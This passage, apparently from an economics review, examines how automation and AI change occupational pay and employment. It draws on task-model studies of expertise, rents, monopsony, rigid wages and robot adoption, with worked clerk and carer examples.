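The formal model assumes elastic demand, which makes it harder to explain why the number of accounting clerks fell by 31 percent in absolute terms. In the model, an occupation that loses simple tasks keeps the same hardest task, so just as many people qualify for it. Its employment falls only relative to occupations that machines have opened to everyone. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the decline: businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, so faster clerks meant fewer clerks. That would mean demand was inelastic, which their model rules out.

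If demand was inelastic, something else must explain the rise in pay. Perhaps the lower-paid clerks left first, which would raise average pay even if no individual clerk earned more. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who works in an occupation from changes in what the same kind of worker earns. Both seem to play a part, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell how much each contributes.

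They rank expertise along a single line for convenience, but their argument requires only that it form a hierarchy. An accountant can count boxes, while someone hired to count boxes can't necessarily keep accounts. As support, they cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that workers who lose routine tasks mainly push down the pay of less educated workers. The hierarchy fits clerks and carers badly, since neither job is a simpler version of the other.

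Autor and Thompson don't model why jobs contain the tasks they do. They point out that most professionals file their own travel claims, because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. That explains why some tasks are kept together, but firms also choose how to divide work. An office could give all the payroll questions to one certified clerk and hire people without certificates for everything else. Where firms can split jobs this way, automating the expert tasks opens the occupation to fewer new workers, because less qualified people already work in it.

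### Measuring expertise in 303 occupations

To test the argument beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the wording of job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. Specialists use words that are rare in general writing and appear mostly in one subject. An index of American school and college reading scores each word by how often it appears and how widely across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance", almost a thousand times rarer, scores 30.5. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale, then averaged the word scores in each task and the task scores in each occupation.

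The method initially rated some simple words, such as "mop," as fairly expert, so the scores were corrected with a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know. Managers' duties still score as too simple because their descriptions are vague. Even so, an occupation scoring one standard deviation higher than another paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018, and much of this relationship remains after controlling for workers' education.

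Next they compared the tasks in the government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O*NET in 2018. Because the two sources use different wording, they matched tasks by meaning, using a language model that places similar texts close together. They found, for example, that file clerks no longer operated keypunches and now entered data into computers.

Across 303 occupations, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 1.8 percent higher wages and about 5 percent lower employment. Wages rose in occupations that lost their simpler tasks and fell in those that lost their more expert ones. These effects are statistically significant, and wages and employment would be expected to move in opposite directions if expertise limits who can enter an occupation. But changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the variation in wage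 growth that remains after controlling for the number of tasks and broad occupation type.

Autor and Thompson ran a stricter test using routine tasks, which fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to under a third in 2018. These had been the expert tasks in some occupations and the simple ones in others. To predict later changes in pay, they calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

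The employment half of this test is weaker, because employment hardly responds when all the occupations are included. The expected fall appears only when the sample excludes four occupations that almost vanished, including telephone operators. The model cannot handle those cases because it assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that no machine can do. But an occupation can lose all its tasks, so leaving out these cases is an important limitation in an argument about automation.

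### Losing tasks without losing pay

Autor and Thompson also counted tasks, the quantity that matters in the basic model. They report that wages rose in occupations that gained tasks but did not fall in those that lost them.

An occupation that lost 10 percent more of its tasks had wages an estimated 2.3 percent lower, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or 5 percent. In the simplest version of the clerks' economy, losing 10 percent of tasks would lower relative pay by about 10 percent when λ is 1 and about 20 percent when it is 0.5, and both effects are too large to fit the estimate.

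One reason is that workers had 38 years to leave, so much of the effect may appear in headcount instead of pay, as it did when clerks could freely become carers. Consistent with this, a loss of 10 percent of tasks went with about 14 percent fewer jobs, leaving out the four occupations that vanished. Another possible reason is measurement error. Matching old and new job descriptions by meaning must count some tasks as lost when they weren't, which pulls the estimated effect on wages towards zero. Counting tasks also gives a trivial task the same weight as one that fills half the day.

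The routine-task test supports the basic model more clearly. Holding constant the predicted change in expertise, occupations with 10 percentage points more routine work to lose had wage growth about 1 percent lower, a statistically significant difference. Both mechanisms therefore seem to operate, but the number of tasks lost affects occupational pay much less than it would in the no-ripples economy.

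### Which workers in the occupation gain

An occupation's average also conceals large differences between the people in it. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who have a separate skill for each task and must do every task in their job that machines don't do. When a machine takes one task, the worker spreads the freed time over the others in proportion to their importance. The change in that worker's log wage is:

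change for the whole occupation + share of time the lost task took × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the lost task)

Skill here means the logarithm of what the worker produces in an hour. The first term includes the displacement and productivity effects, and it is the same for everyone in the occupation.

Suppose each clerk in the original economy, with λ = 1 and software at 0.8, has to do the whole job. The ten automated tasks used to take a quarter of a clerk's time. Anna was twice as fast as the average clerk at those ten tasks, Ben was half as fast, and both are average at the other thirty.

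| | Wage before | Wage after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clerk | 1 | 0.876 | −12% |
| Anna | 1.189 | 0.876 | −26% |
| Ben | 0.841 | 0.876 | +4% |

Ben gains even though his occupation has lost a quarter of its tasks, because the software took over the tasks he was bad at. Freund and Mann give the example of junior lawyers, who have long spent much of their time reviewing documents. If a language model does the reviewing, the lawyers spend more time with clients, which benefits those who are better at working with clients than at reviewing documents.

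Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET task statements into 38 clusters and estimated skills using the wages and job choices of people in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. They then calculated what would happen if language models automated part of each cluster, using exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024 to set the size of each part.

Workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average because they can concentrate on what they do best, while those in highly exposed occupations lose on average because many chose the job for the skills that machines now supply. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Those who stay and lose tend to have no better option, because their next-best occupations rely on the same skills and have lost value too. People who move into exposed occupations tend to gain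 because the transformed job suits them better than their old one.

This calculation covers one scenario, which is already dated. Language models can do far more now than when Eloundou and colleagues scored the tasks, so more occupations have probably passed the point at which the average worker loses.

### Exposure in a few tasks or in all of them

Two technologies that save the same amount of labour can have different effects depending on how the saving is spread across tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which did nearly everything an operator did, with a program that files an academic economist's expense reports. The operators had no other tasks to move to, whereas the economist can spend the saved time on research.

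Comparing two kinds of software in the clerks' economy, again with λ = 1, shows how this affects pay. The first can do all forty clerical tasks at 0.9 a unit, saving 10 percent on each. The second can do only five of the forty, but at 0.2 a unit, saving 80 percent on each. Both save an average of 10 percent over the forty tasks.

The first kind of software competes with clerks in all their tasks, so no clerk can earn more than 0.9. Carers earn 1.11, so the clerks' relative wage is 0.81. With the second kind, clerks keep thirty-five tasks in which the software can't compete, and they earn 1.04 while carers earn 1.18. The clerks' relative wage still falls, to 0.875, but their real wage rises.

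Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, looked for the same pattern in American firms between 2010 and 2023. They used the résumés of employees who built AI systems to work out what each firm used AI for, then compared those uses with O*NET's task descriptions. After firms used AI for a task, they asked for the related skills less often in their job advertisements.

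Firms don't adopt AI at random, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Hampole and colleagues therefore used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper to adopt. They found that when an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, that share rose by about 7.5 percent.

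Growth in the firms that adopted AI offset most of the remaining loss. Compared with the least exposed occupations, highly paid, highly exposed ones lost about 3 percent of employment within firms, but their share of total employment rose slightly. The study measures employment, not pay, so it is indirect evidence on relative wages. It also ends in 2023, before most firms had started using generative AI. Newer systems can do many more of an office worker's tasks, so exposure may become less concentrated, which would shrink the offsetting gain.

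### When AI makes a task easier

Machines can also lower the skill that a task requires without taking it over. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification and distinguish it from automation and from augmentation, which makes people at every skill level faster. Simplification lets many more people do the task. For example, a clerk who has never studied bookkeeping can close the accounts with an AI system's help.

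In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers have five kinds of skill, learn on the job and choose between occupations. A worker who is one point below a task's requirement for one skill, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3 percent less productive at that task. Althoff and Reichardt used several language models to rate how far AI could automate, speed up or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent.

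Augmentation raises average wages by 22 percent and automation raises them by 8 percent. Simplification lowers them by about 3 percent, because people learn less from easier work. Asriyan and colleagues found a similar loss when machines take over junior tasks. But simplification also accounts for almost all of the fall in inequality. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

Simplification affects pay much as the loss of expert tasks does in *Expertise*. In the moderate scenario, architecture and engineering gain some of the most workers and lose the most in relative pay, because more people can do the work. The number of building cleaners falls, and they become better paid. By contrast, AI can automate all twelve of telemarketers' tasks, so most of the adjustment is in employment and their relative wage hardly changes.

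Althoff and Reichardt offer radiologists as an example that fits. Between 2016 and 2024, as AI tools spread through American radiology departments, the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers. Their pay grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all workers. These changes are in the expected direction, but the explanation is doubtful. Radiologists still need a medical degree and years of specialist training, so AI can hardly have let in people with less training in that time.

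Althoff and Reichardt's model also differs from Freund and Mann's on social skills. Freund and Mann project that these skills will become more valuable because AI automates information processing and leaves people with the social part of the job. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, social skills lose value because AI also helps less skilled people with the remaining tasks. Both models imply that analytical or verbal ability will pay less and that low earners will gain more than high earners, although the difference in gains is small in Freund and Mann's.

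When Althoff and Reichardt add to their model the costs of adopting AI, estimated from how people used AI at work in 2024, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28 to 0.3 percent, and the ratio of high to low wages falls by 15 percent instead of 24. The model has no unemployment, so people who lose one job always find another.

### Which claim about relative wages survives

Most of this is compatible with the task model. Its wage equation contains both a group's task share and its number of workers, and the two kinds of clerk fit it better than they first appear to. At the hourly rates in the first table, an hour's pay for all accounting clerks together fell from $21.2 million in 1980 to $20.2 million in 2018. The average wage and the number of American workers both rose over the period, so accounting clerks' share of all pay fell, as expected if they lost task share. Clerks' average hourly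 pay rose because their number fell faster than their total pay.

Inventory clerks lost tasks to computers, but their combined pay for an hour of work rose from $7.7 million to $18.4 million. Their share of all pay also grew, perhaps because warehouses multiplied. Their relative wage still fell because their number nearly tripled.

This reply is weak if economists measure task share by pay, because the wage equation then becomes an accounting identity that no evidence could contradict. The equation can explain wages only if economists measure lost tasks separately from pay. Autor and Thompson do this and find a modest effect on pay.

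The task model can also include the entry of less qualified workers, as a stronger version of the ripple effects that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. When software takes over the tasks that kept carers out of clerical jobs, carers compete closely with clerks for the remaining tasks. This violates the simplest wage equation's assumption that different groups of workers don't compete for the same tasks.

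An occupation's average pay can rise while the workers who left it are worse off, so it helps to follow people instead of occupations. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) matched patents to job tasks and used American administrative records to follow workers' earnings. Workers exposed to labour-saving technology later earned less. Some of them, like Anna, may have lost the tasks they were best at, which an occupation's average pay would not show.

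The model still predicts that if machines reduce one group of workers' share of tasks more than another's, the first group's relative wage falls, provided that the number of workers in each group and who can do the remaining tasks stay the same. But relative pay need not fall in every occupation with exposed tasks. It can rise if demand for the occupation's output is elastic enough or if enough workers leave. It can also fall without any automation, when AI makes the work easier for others to do. Exposure scores don't measure any of these things, so estimates of how pay has changed in AI-exposed occupations cannot by themselves confirm or refute the model.

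## When pay is not equal to marginal product

So far every worker's pay has equalled his or her marginal product. In practice a job can pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, an employer can pay less than the worker adds to output, and a law or contract can stop pay from falling. Each of these conditions alters how automation affects the displaced occupation, and in some cases automation lowers the economy's productivity.

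### Jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere

A worker earns a rent when their job pays more than they could get elsewhere. Some employers pay rents to keep staff diligent, and some workers get them through a union or a licence that keeps others out of the occupation. Extra pay for a rare skill is not a rent, nor is extra pay that only makes up for the danger of a job.

Suppose a payroll job pays 1.2, the clerk who holds it could earn 1.0 elsewhere, and software could do the same work for 1.1. The firm buys the software and saves 0.1. The clerk moves to a job where he adds 1.0 to output, but the software uses up 1.1 in goods, so the economy ends up 0.1 poorer. The clerk loses 0.2, of which 0.1 goes to the firm and its customers and the other 0.1 is the economy's net loss.

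This happens because the firm compares the software's cost with the clerk's wage, while the output lost by keeping him in the job is what he could produce elsewhere. It also requires that the clerk can't give up part of the rent. If he could offer to work for 1.05, the firm would keep him and both would be better off than with the software. But a national union contract may forbid the offer, and a firm that pays extra to keep its staff diligent would not want to accept it.

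*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents of this kind to the task model. Among the tasks that machines could do, firms first automate those with the highest rents because this saves them the most, so workers lose the rents as well as the tasks.

To see the effect on a whole economy, suppose that ten of the clerks' forty tasks are payroll work, which always pays 20 percent more than other clerical work, and that λ is 1. About 22 of the 100 clerks have payroll jobs, and the others would like one. Then software becomes available that can do payroll for 1.0 a unit. It would have saved firms nothing in the original economy, where every clerk earned 1, but a payroll clerk here costs 1.148, so firms automate all ten tasks.

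| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk's wage | 1.148 | no such jobs |
| Other clerks' wage | 0.957 | 0.848 |
| Average clerk's wage | 0.998 | 0.848 |
| Carer's wage | 0.998 | 1.131 |
| Output | 249.6 | 282.8 |
| Net output | 199.7 | 198.0 |

Every clerk still has a job, but the former payroll clerks earn 26 percent less than before and the other clerks 11 percent less. The software took over the work of 21.7 percent of clerks, which without rents would have lowered clerks' relative wage by the same percentage. It falls by 25 percent instead, because the better-paid clerical jobs are gone. Net output falls by 0.9 percent and the average wage falls with it, although firms can get as many machines as they like at the same price.

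Software removes the unjustified premium but makes the economy poorer, because it moves clerks out of the work where they added most. An extra clerk added 1.148 in payroll and only 0.957 in other clerical work. If the premium disappeared without automation, net output would rise to 200, because the premium had kept firms from hiring enough payroll clerks.

In the no-ripples economy, the formula for the productivity gain becomes:

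TFP change = sum over groups of (income share × task loss × [R × cost saving − (R − 1)])

R is the average rent in the automated jobs relative to the group's average, so an R of 1.2 means that those jobs paid 20 percent more. The cost saving includes the rent the firm no longer pays. When R is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one. When R is above 1, automation lowers TFP if the cost saving is less than 1 − 1/R, which is about 17 percent when R is 1.2. The firm that replaced a payroll clerk paid 1.2 with software costing 1.1 saved 8 percent, so the switch lowered TFP.

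### How large the lost rents were in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents between 1980 and 2016 among 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They first compared better- and worse-paid members of the same group. For every 10 percentage points of extra task loss, pay fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group's pay scale and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, it fell by about as much as at the bottom. They conclude that the low-paid members had no rents to lose, and that machines could not do some of the best-paid work.

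They then tested directly whether automation had moved workers out of high-rent jobs. They identified these jobs by their pay relative to other jobs held by similar workers, by how much pay people lost after being laid off from them, and by how rarely people quit them. The estimates varied, but the central one is that the automated jobs paid about 35 percent more than the workers could have earned elsewhere. Lost rents account for about a fifth of the fall in the relative wages of the groups exposed to automation.

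Adding up all the effects, they estimate that automation explains 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups. Lower demand for the displaced workers accounts for 42 percentage points of this and lost rents for the other 10. Lost rents also help explain why real pay fell for some groups. The model implies that automation lowered the real pay of men without a college degree by 2.4 percent if rents are left out and by 8 percent if they are included. The actual fall was 6.5 percent.

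By the same estimates, automation's cost savings raised TFP by 3 percent over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 2.7 points of that. The net gain of 0.3 percent is fragile. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on savings for most technologies, so they applied the 30 percent saving from industrial robots to all of them. When R is 1.35, automation raises productivity only if it saves more than 26 percent, which is close to the assumed 30. If the rents were 20 percent instead of 35, the net gain in TFP would be 1.3 percent, and if they were 50 percent, TFP would have fallen by about 0.5 percent. By the formula, about a third of the gain would remain if the cost saving were 40 percent.

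It is also hard to be sure that the extra pay was a rent. Like a worker earning a rent, Anna, the clerk who was twice as fast as others at the automated tasks, would have earned more than most of her group, lost pay when she lost those tasks, and been unlikely to quit beforehand. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for workers who are better at everything, and adjusting for unpleasant jobs with a 1977 survey of working conditions barely changes their results. But a skill that is valuable in only one kind of job would look much like a rent in their data. The distinction matters more for productivity than for wages. Anna could respond to cheap software by accepting less for payroll work, so firms would replace her only if the software was still cheaper.

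### When workers have few other offers

An employer that faces little competition for workers can pay them less than they add to output, which economists call monopsony. How much less depends on how many workers would leave if it cut their pay. If a 1 percent pay cut makes e percent of workers leave, the employer's best wage is:

wage = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

*Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) summarises earlier reviews of this research. The median estimate from studies that measure e directly is 1.4, which would mean workers receive only 58 percent of their marginal product. After corrections, the gap is about 12 percent. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimates that the average German manufacturing firm pays 79 cents for each euro that an additional worker brings in, and the median firm 89 cents.

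A gap between pay and marginal product does not by itself change the prediction about relative wages. If every employer paid clerks and carers 88 percent of their marginal product, clerks would still earn three quarters of a carer's wage after software at 0.8 took over ten of their tasks, because the 88 percent cancels out, as output did. Underpayment is not always a sign of inefficiency either, as Kline (2025) explains in *Labor Market Monopsony*. If everyone works the same hours whatever they earn, and all employers underpay by the same proportion, underpayment only moves income from workers to employers.

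The relative wage does change if automation makes it harder for clerks to find another employer. Suppose that after the software arrives, clerks receive only 79 percent of their marginal product while carers still receive 88 percent. Clerks then earn 0.69 and carers 1.03, so the clerks' relative wage falls to 0.67 instead of 0.75. Employment and net output are the same as without monopsony. But employers' profits rise from 24 goods to about 32, and this increase is larger than the gain in net output, so the average wage falls.

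Employer power also gives firms a reason to automate too much. Imagine an office that is the main employer in its town. It pays its ten clerks $160 a day each, but could keep nine of them for $156 each. The tenth clerk therefore costs it $196, which is his own $160 plus $4 more for each of the others. If software can do his work for $180, the office buys it and saves $16, even though the software costs $20 more than his wage. The other nine clerks lose $36 between them. If the tenth clerk has another use for his time that is worth $160 to him, the town as a whole is $20 worse off.

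*Monopsony and Automation* (Azar, Chugunova and colleagues, 2023) builds this incentive into a task model and finds that employers with more power over wages automate more, up to the limit of what machines can do. New technology can have a larger or smaller effect where employers have more of this power. If powerful employers have automated everything possible while others still find workers cheaper, only the powerful ones will use a new machine. If all employers are at the limit, a new machine may reduce jobs more where competition is stronger.

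One study compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2015, using robot installations in European industries to predict each area's exposure to robots. The loss of employment was about 60 percent larger in areas where a few employers dominated hiring (the 75th percentile of concentration) than in areas where hiring was spread more widely (the 25th percentile). The fall in hourly wages, measured up to 2007, was 35 percent larger. In the concentrated areas, more people left the labour force, while unemployment rose by about the same amount as elsewhere.

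This pattern could arise because employers with more power automate more, but Azar and colleagues had no data on how many robots firms in each area had bought. It could also arise if firms everywhere bought the same number of robots and displaced workers in concentrated areas had fewer other employers to turn to. In either case, the competitive model understates the losses in those areas.

Robots may also strengthen employers without replacing anyone, because a firm can threaten to install them. Byambasuren found that German areas more exposed to robots had a wider gap between pay and marginal product for workers in routine jobs, but only where unions were weak, mainly in the east. Generative AI may also be weakening workers' outside options, since *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that workers more exposed to it changed jobs less often.

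### When pay cannot fall

A minimum wage can discourage automation where employers have power over pay. If the office in the example could not legally pay less than $160, dismissing the tenth clerk would no longer lower the pay of the other nine. It would save only $160, so software costing $180 would not be worth buying.

Where employers compete for workers, a wage that cannot fall makes automation more harmful. Suppose that in the original economy, with λ = 1, a union contract keeps clerks' pay at 1 when software at 0.8 takes over ten of their tasks.

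| | Before | Clerks' pay can fall | Clerks' pay stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's wage | 1 | 0.876 | 1 |
| Clerks employed | 100 | 100 | 79.3 |
| Total pay of clerks | 100 | 87.6 | 79.3 |
| Carer's wage | 1 | 1.168 | 1.057 |
| Output | 250 | 292.0 | 264.3 |
| Net output | 200 | 204.4 | 185.0 |

The clerks' relative wage falls by only 5 percent, but a fifth of them lose their jobs. Net output falls by 7.5 percent because the clerks who would have moved to other clerical tasks now produce nothing. But net output per employed worker rises by 3 percent, so a researcher who looked only at people with jobs would see higher productivity and only a small fall in clerks' relative pay.

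Better software reduces the loss. If the software cost less than about 0.59, net output would be higher than before despite the lost jobs. Firms would employ all 100 clerks again only if the cost fell to 0.316, the same level at which clerks' pay returned to 1 when it was free to adjust.

American data suggest that some of the adjustment takes this form. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation had 12 percent lower relative wages and worked 8.2 percent fewer hours per person. In a competitive model with λ at 0.5 and a standard estimate of how hours respond to pay, the wage would fall by at most 10 percent and hours by at most 5. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that rents and other departures from competition explain the difference, but they have not tested this.

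Institutions that hold up pay are stronger in much of Europe than in the United States. According to the online magazine ProMarket, collective agreements cover about 82 percent of workers in Denmark and about 12 percent in the United States. If automation reached both places, the model with rigid wages would predict that wage inequality rises less and employment falls more in Europe.

The first part of the prediction roughly holds. In the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues review, the pay premium of college graduates rose in the United States, Britain and Sweden, stayed the same in France and Italy, and fell in the Netherlands and Spain. Labour shares and the number of routine jobs have also fallen in Europe, as one would expect if firms there automated too. The only support in the review for the prediction about employment is Pierre Cahuc's argument about France.

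But the comparison is weak evidence about automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues offer institutions only as one possible explanation. They know of no systematic study of how automation affected inequality in Europe. Without a measure of how many tasks each group lost in each country, nobody can tell whether the shock was smaller in Europe or wages there fell less in response to the same shock. A faster rise in the number of graduates would also hold down their pay premium, whatever the unions did.

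Europe looks less different by other measures. The gap between high and low earners has widened in Germany, Finland and Sweden since 1990, and in one of the reviewed studies France is the only country where it appears not to have grown. Germany's history only partly fits the institutional explanation. The lowest wages in West Germany stagnated or fell from the early 1990s, and Byambasuren reports that union agreements there lost coverage from the mid-1980s, and faster after the mid-1990s. But inequality among West German men had been rising since the 1970s, before coverage began to fall.

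Within a single country, fewer hires at unchanged pay may also reflect rigid wages. According to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), firms more exposed to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had weaker demand for labour, yet the pay in their job advertisements grew faster. Rigid wages would explain why pay did not fall, but not why it grew faster. The study averages pay over all of a firm's advertisements, so the average would rise if the firm stopped advertising junior jobs, even if it offered nobody more.

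## Evidence from computers and robots

No official statistic records which tasks machines have taken over from people, so to test the model, economists have to estimate each group's task loss from other data. They then check whether the groups that lost more tasks also fell behind in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for the United States between 1980 and 2016, when office computers and industrial robots spread, before generative AI. Other economists have counted the robots that firms bought, or followed individual workers as their employers adopted the machines.

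### Measuring lost tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the same 500 demographic groups as in their study of rents. They estimate each group's task loss from the fall in the labour share of the industries where it works and the amount of routine work it does there.

The labour share matters because, if λ is 1 and markets are competitive, it falls only when machines take over tasks, and in proportion to the share of people's tasks they take over. In the clerks' economy, software took over 10 of the 80 tasks that people did, or an eighth, and the labour share also fell by an eighth, from 80 to 70 percent of output.

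To divide an industry's loss among its workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines take over only routine tasks, and that every group in the industry loses the same proportion of its routine work:

task loss = (routine share of the group's pay / routine share of the industry's pay) × percentage fall in the industry's labour share

Suppose that all clerical work is routine and no care work is. Routine work then accounts for all of clerks' pay and half of all pay, so the ratio of the two shares is 2. Multiplying 12.5 percent by 2 gives 25 percent, which is exactly the share of their tasks that clerks lost. For carers the formula gives zero. A group's average across its industries uses pay from 1980, before most of the machines were introduced.

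Labour shares also fall for other reasons, such as higher profit margins, so Acemoglu and Restrepo prefer a version of the measure that uses only the part of the fall they can link to automation. They collected data for 49 industries on industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery (equipment built for particular production tasks). These technologies explain 45 percent of the differences between industries in how the labour share changed. Carmakers, metal producers and legal services are among the most automated industries by this measure.

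### What happened to the groups' pay

Some groups of workers lost about a quarter of their tasks, while others lost almost none. Groups in the middle of the 1980 pay scale lost the most, and people without a degree lost many more than people with one. Real wages fell by 12 percent in the fifth of workers who lost the most tasks and rose by about 26 percent among those who lost the fewest.

Across the 500 groups, each extra percentage point of task loss went with about 1.6 percent lower pay. White men aged 26 to 35 without a high-school degree lost about 25 percent of their tasks, which corresponds to a 40 percent fall in their relative wage. The estimate drops to between 1.3 and 1.4 percent after controls for sex, education, work in manufacturing and the growth of each group's industries. Task loss accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the differences between groups in wage growth. (This says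 nothing about pay differences inside a group, for example between two female graduates of the same age.)

Controlling for task loss also removes most of the rise in college graduates' relative pay, which the older model of skilled and unskilled workers set out to explain. Graduates' pay rose by 25 percent relative to that of high-school graduates over the period, but among groups with the same task loss, it rose no faster.

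Employment moved in the same direction as pay. In groups whose task loss was 10 percentage points higher, the share of people in work fell by 4.4 points more, mostly because people stopped looking for jobs.

In their later survey, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effects of new tasks and automation together. A group that gained 10 percent more tasks had 8.5 percent higher relative pay and worked 26 percent more hours per person, while a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks had 12 percent lower relative pay and worked 8.2 percent fewer hours. Together, lost and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. In the wage equation, gaining and losing a task have equal and opposite effects. The pay estimates are close to this, but hours respond about three times as strongly to new tasks as to lost ones. Some of the new tasks may be a result of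 growth rather than a cause of it, since firms are more likely to develop new specialities in occupations that are already growing.

### How well the design holds up

The estimates would be misleading if the groups that lost tasks had already been falling behind for other reasons. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this using wages from 1950 to 1980. Pay grew by about half in all groups, and the groups that later lost tasks did not do noticeably worse. The results also barely change after controlling for competition from China, the decline of unions, rising markups and other kinds of investment.

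A more serious worry is that the task-loss measure could be picking up anything that hurt routine workers after 1980. Robots, software and machinery explain less than half of the differences between industries, yet the two versions of the measure are almost identical across the 500 groups, presumably because groups differ more in how much routine work they do than in how automated their industries are. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo added each group's share of routine work as a separate variable. It did not predict wages, while task loss still did. Routine workers fell behind mainly in industries where the labour share had dropped sharply, which is hard to explain without something like automation.

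The 500 groups are also not independent, because the same 49 industries supply all the task losses and a shock to one industry affects many groups at once. The main results hold with margins of error that allow for this. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on machines in government and assumed no automation there, which seems doubtful for workers such as tax office clerks.

The assumption about routine work is harder to defend. Identifying automatable jobs from the text of patents instead gives similar results, so the results don't depend much on one particular list of routine occupations. But the formula also assumes that every group in an industry loses its routine work at the same rate. If a bank's software takes over all of its data entry but none of the routine work at the counter, the measure spreads the loss over both. The measure also treats all routine tasks alike, although, as Autor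 and Thompson argue, losing expert tasks and losing simple ones can move pay in opposite directions.

An advantage of comparing demographic groups instead of occupations is that workers stay in their group when they change occupation. If a man without a high-school degree leaves a factory for a fast-food restaurant, his lower pay still counts in his group's wages. But the makeup of a group can change. Far fewer Americans lacked a high-school degree in 2016 than in 1980, and those who still did may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that lowered their pay. Controlling for the size of each group does not weaken the results, but it cannot rule out this possibility.

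Finally, the regression measures only relative wages, because its constant absorbs the output growth that every group shares. In the clerks' economy, the slope would be the same for software at 0.8, which made clerks poorer, as for software at 0.316, which did not.

### From relative wages to real wages

To estimate real wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the task losses into the full model, with λ set to 0.5 and an assumed cost saving of 30 percent on every automated task. They also estimate ripple effects by measuring how much a group's pay was lowered by task losses among groups of similar age and education, or in similar occupations and industries.

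In the model, output growth alone would raise every group's wage by close to 45 percent, even though the technology adds only 3.4 percent to TFP over 36 years. The effect is this large because most of the extra output goes into machines, as in the clerks' economy, and because a λ of 0.5 doubles the effect of output on wages. Displacement offsets most of this gain, leaving the average real wage 5.2 percent higher.

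The direct loss of tasks alone would account for as much as 94 percent of the changes in pay between groups. Ripple effects reduce this share to about half, because displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs and so shift part of their loss to them. White male high-school graduates aged 26 to 35 lose 13.3 percent of their real wage before ripple effects and 5.5 percent after. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a high-school degree gain 2.6 percent before and lose 3.3 percent after.

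In the full model, automation explains about 80 percent of the rise in the college premium. It lowers the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8 percent and those of women without one by 2.3 percent. The men's actual real earnings fell by about 15 percent, so automation accounts for more than half of their loss. Real wages fall in 131 groups in the model, which made up 42 percent of the population in 1980, compared with 121 groups making up 53 percent in the data. The model leaves much of the growth in pay at the top unexplained, especially for people with postgraduate degrees.

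These real-wage figures are much less well supported than the relative ones. The TFP gain follows almost directly from the assumed saving. The automated tasks were worth about 10 percent of GDP, so a 30 percent saving on them raises TFP by about 3 percent. If machines had saved 15 percent instead, the gain would have been about half as large and low-paid workers would have lost more. Actual TFP grew by 35 percent over the period, so most of the growth came from other sources.

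### Robots in four countries

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or move goods without an operator. They are easier to observe than automation in general because the International Federation of Robotics counts how many each sector installs, and customs records show which firms import them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, so a zone with many car workers counts as highly exposed. Before 1990, the zones that later became heavily exposed had followed similar trends to the others. In the working paper, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by between 0.25 and 0.5 percent. Brown, summarising the published version for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that wages fell by 0.42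 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. These are averages over all workers in a zone, and the losses were larger in manufacturing and in blue-collar jobs.

The same method gives a different result in Germany, where industry uses far more robots. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, compared 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. To separate the effect of robots from booms in particular German industries, they predicted exposure from robot installations in seven other European countries. Each extra robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about 2 new jobs appeared in other sectors, mostly in business services such as cleaning, security and IT. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered manufacturing pay by about 0.11 percent and raised pay in other sectors by about 0.09 percent. Neither pay estimate differs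 clearly from zero under the more cautious of the two margins of error they report.

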